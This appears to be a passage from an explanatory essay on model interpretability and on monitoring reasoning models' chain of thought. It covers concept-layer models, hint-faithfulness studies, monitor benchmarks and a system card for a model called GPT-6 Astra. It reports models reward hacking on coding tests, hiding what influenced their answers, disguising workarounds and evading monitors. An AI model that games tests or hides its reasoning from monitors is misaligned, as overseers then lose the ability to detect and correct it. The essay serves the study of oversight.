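Steerling scores 10 percent below the average of the other five models in the first column and 26 percent below it in the second. The columns use different sets of tests, so the drop in scores between them means little, but Steerling is clearly further behind its peers after instruction training. It leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek in the first column only because of one test of school mathematics. All five of the other models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

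This comparison can't separate the concept layer's effect on performance from the effects of less computing power, different data and a different way of generating text. Better evidence comes from much smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The performance lost to the layer did not appear to grow with scale. However, the layer made up as much as 89 percent of the smallest models' parameters, which exaggerates their loss and may make the trend look more favourable than it is. Still, the computing power Steerling's design needs seems much closer to that of an ordinary model than to the hundredfold increase required by weight sparsity.

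### What have these designs caught?

The long-list mistake is the clearest failure that either team found by reading a model. It was harmless and came from a small model trained on Python, but it was a real mistake that dense models also made.

Guide Labs has no comparable example from Steerling. Its paper describes four problems in the main training run, which the team discovered in other ways:

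- **Declining knowledge.** Scores on two standard tests fell from about the middle of the run. The team traced this to hiding too many words at a time.
- **Overlapping concepts.** A statistical measure showed that named and unnamed concepts had begun to carry the same information.
- **Weak mathematics and code.** Tests at the end of the run revealed this, and the team blamed a shortage of such material in the training data.
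- **Poor steering.** Researchers noticed this when they tried to steer the model.

The overlap measure required a concept layer, but the fault it revealed was in that layer. No one in the four cases read a strange concept in an explanation and traced it to a fault in the model's behaviour, the way the pneumonia team did with asthma.

Steerling can also search its training data for passages similar to an output. This might be its most useful feature for an auditor, since searching the training data probably helped most when Anthropic's teams found a planted objective. The search uses a separate model to compare passages, and Guide Labs says it shows which passages resemble the output, not which ones influenced it. Developers of an ordinary model could offer a similar search if they were willing to open their training data.

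No one has yet shown that either design can catch an unintended aim. The OpenAI circuits handle quotation marks, brackets and variable types. Eight of Steerling's 33,732 labels relate to alignment, but their training examples mark what a passage is about. A concept learned that way could activate when the model discusses deception but not when the model writes a deceptive letter about something else.

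Neither paper tests its design against post hoc tools on the same fault. The bracket mistake would make an easy first test. Without being told what the fault was, one group could examine a dense model with sparse autoencoders or ordinary prompting while another read the sparse model. Guide Labs could run a harder test, since it has already trained small models with and without the concept layer. It could plant the same hidden behaviour in both kinds, include some models without it, and count how many faults each group of auditors found and how many false alarms they raised.

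## Does a model's written reasoning reveal its failures?

Sparse training and concept layers are meant to make a network's internal values readable. Many language models already do part of their work in ordinary words. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, and then uses that text to produce its answer.

Suppose a lender asks a reasoning model to assess Ana's file. The model writes that she has one missed payment, that using 80 percent of her card limit is high, and that the overall risk is too great, then declines her. This text is a form of built-in transparency, because the developer trained the model to reason in writing before it answers, and the words can affect the answer. But the network still computes each word from activations that nobody can easily read, and card use may have had nothing to do with the refusal. A strict concept bottleneck model computes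 its prediction only from its stated concepts, whereas a reasoning model can reach an answer without relying on the reasons it writes.

### Text as working memory

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason to expect a model's written reasoning to matter. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can't pass a result from a late layer directly back to an early one. To build on that result in a long calculation, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again.

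A small transformer that could do four steps of a calculation each time it produced a token could solve a three-step problem without writing down any intermediate results. For a problem with 12 steps, each depending on the last, it would have to write down at least two. If it wrote only two, an overseer could read those, but the other nine would stay inside the network.

If serious sabotage takes long planning, some of the plan should appear in the text. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even though they don't need to. This can also expose misbehaviour, but a clean text is then only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues add that even on a hard task, the written part may look innocent while the incriminating part stays in the activations. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, compares this to a revolutionary who knows the secret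 police will read her notebook but can still use it for train times.

Written reasoning is most promising for detecting unintended aims, which outcome audits are likely to miss. Developers reward a model's final answers for looking helpful and harmless, but they usually don't grade the reasoning directly, so it can reveal intentions that the answers would not. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. In another case, a model wrote that it was transferring money because a website had instructed it to.

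### Hints that change the answer

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often models mention what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

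In a further experiment, they trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer more than 99 percent of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2 percent of cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints in the prompts. In one test, models answer separately whether A is larger than B and whether B is larger than A. A model that consistently answers yes to both and argues for each answer must be leaving something out of its written reasoning. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

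The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they are percentages of different sets of cases. The 25 percent figure is based only on cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, while the 0.04 percent figure is based on all question pairs, most of which gave the model no reason to contradict itself. A developer could quote either figure as a measure of faithfulness.

Copying a hint also takes very little reasoning, so these tests mostly measure whether models mention things they don't need to write down, and provide less evidence about long plans.

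A more direct test is to edit the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then let the model continue. In Ana's case, an auditor could change "80 percent" to "20 percent". If the model still declined her, card use might not have been the reason, although the model could also have used the original figure from her file.

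Nobody can run that test on the refusal letter from Ana's second lender, because software writes the letter after the model has produced the score. Like a model's written reasoning, the letter gives plausible reasons in familiar words, but neither is evidence about the model until someone has tested its link to the computation. Blattner and Spiess tested that link for refusal reasons, and hint tests do so for written reasoning. The results for written reasoning don't carry over to scorecards or boosted trees, which write nothing before they score an applicant.

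*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes the link between a model's computation and its written reasoning from the link between that reasoning and its reader. Faithful reasoning is no use if the reader misses the important line. But a text that leaves out nearly everything the network computed can still be useful, because a line like "Let's hack" is enough to make an overseer look at what the model does next.

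### Reading the reasoning or watching the actions

Most readers of written reasoning are other language models, since no company has enough staff to read it all. In a 2025 paper on *CoT Monitoring*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much access to the reasoning helps a monitor catch cheating. They used transcripts of a model that had learned two ways to pass coding tests without solving the problems, one of which was to end the program before all the tests had run. A monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs caught 60 percent of these cases, while one that could also read the reasoning caught 95 percent.

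OpenAI introduced a wider set of tests in December 2025, in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, and released most of the data the following April. The tests ask a monitor three kinds of question:

| Kind of test | What the monitor has to judge |
|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change that researchers made, such as adding a hint, influenced the answer |
| Process | Which steps the model took on a task with few valid solutions |
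| Outcome | Whether the output has a measurable property, such as code that cheats |

The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of positive cases it catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25, and one that judges 90 percent of each group correctly scores 0.81. The score does not depend on how rare misbehaviour is, so a monitor that scores well could still raise mostly false alarms in use, as a probe can.

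Monitors that read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer can therefore sometimes make a system easier to oversee by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, though this takes more computing power.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was less revealing at most lengths than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions also generally did worse on Astra.

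Most of the drop came from Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it remained in some cases. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent argument for them. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint.

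Monitors that saw only the models' actions did better on Astra than on Sol. This was partly real progress, because Astra's final answers more often cited what had influenced them. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored as easier to monitor because it hid them less skilfully.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, also examined Astra. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is even roughly right, Astra can do many more tasks than Sol without writing out its reasoning.

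Astra could also control its reasoning text much better than Sol, following AISI's instructions about the text in 93 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for Sol. Only six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI told it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning that a hard task required.

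### Why models need fewer words

Korbak and colleagues had warned that a new architecture could remove the need for written reasoning. Some experimental models pass internal values instead of words from one step to the next. A milder version, recurrent depth, sends the text through the same layers several times before the model writes the next token. If the small transformer above ran its layers three times, it could finish all 12 steps without writing anything.

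*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and that OpenAI thinks this did little harm. Tomek Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. The commentary gives two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. The drop was larger than the earlier trend suggested, and it was concentrated in tests where a model might have something to hide. That pattern is suggestive, but the tasks in those tests may also need little written reasoning.

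Looping a model's layers doesn't always make its written reasoning less informative. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model with its layers repeated four, six and eight times. On some tasks, more loops hurt the monitor that saw only final answers more than the one that read the reasoning. In several examples, the answers got shorter and stopped mentioning a cue in the prompt, but the reasoning still mentioned it. Because the model is so small, these results are weak evidence about Astra.

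Changing the architecture back might not be enough. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models did more without written reasoning when their initial training had made them better at predicting text. Developers can't easily avoid this effect, because the purpose of that training is to improve prediction. The study also found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI measured these two abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, and concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

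AISI reached a similar view from its own tests of several frontier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Keeping the text useful

Training a model against a monitor can make its reasoning less informative, so *CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to leave the reasoning text largely alone and accept some loss of performance. Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that under the EU's code of practice, this reporting takes the form of a filing to the EU's AI Office.

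OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions together, both inside the company and whenever outside customers let the model use tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of its internal system in order: activation probes, a language model that reviews the work, an agent that investigates, and finally people. A probe might catch something the model never writes down, although probes have weaknesses too.

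OpenAI has said that its monitor for internal coding agents flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other behaviour. That is encouraging, but it's a fairly low standard, because employees report only what they notice. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra also respected security limits better in other tests, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

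People outside the company see much less. Developers often show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning, and in AISI's tests up to 80 percent of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Publishing all the reasoning could also backfire because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the company will then be under pressure to train it to look respectable. Ana has a legal right to reasons for a refusal, but she would probably never see the raw text behind a language model's recommendation.

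Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose making the text more informative with an extra stage of training that uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning C for its mutual information with the model's output Y:

I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

Here H(Y) is a reader's uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty left after reading it. If approval and refusal seem equally likely at first, and the reasoning always shows which the output will be, the reasoning provides one bit of information. The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without that problem.

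A text can score well on this measure without giving the real reason. For example, "I will decline her" provides the same one bit as a full account of Ana's missed payment. An auditor would still have to change the payment record, or add a hint, and see whether the reasoning changed along with the answer.
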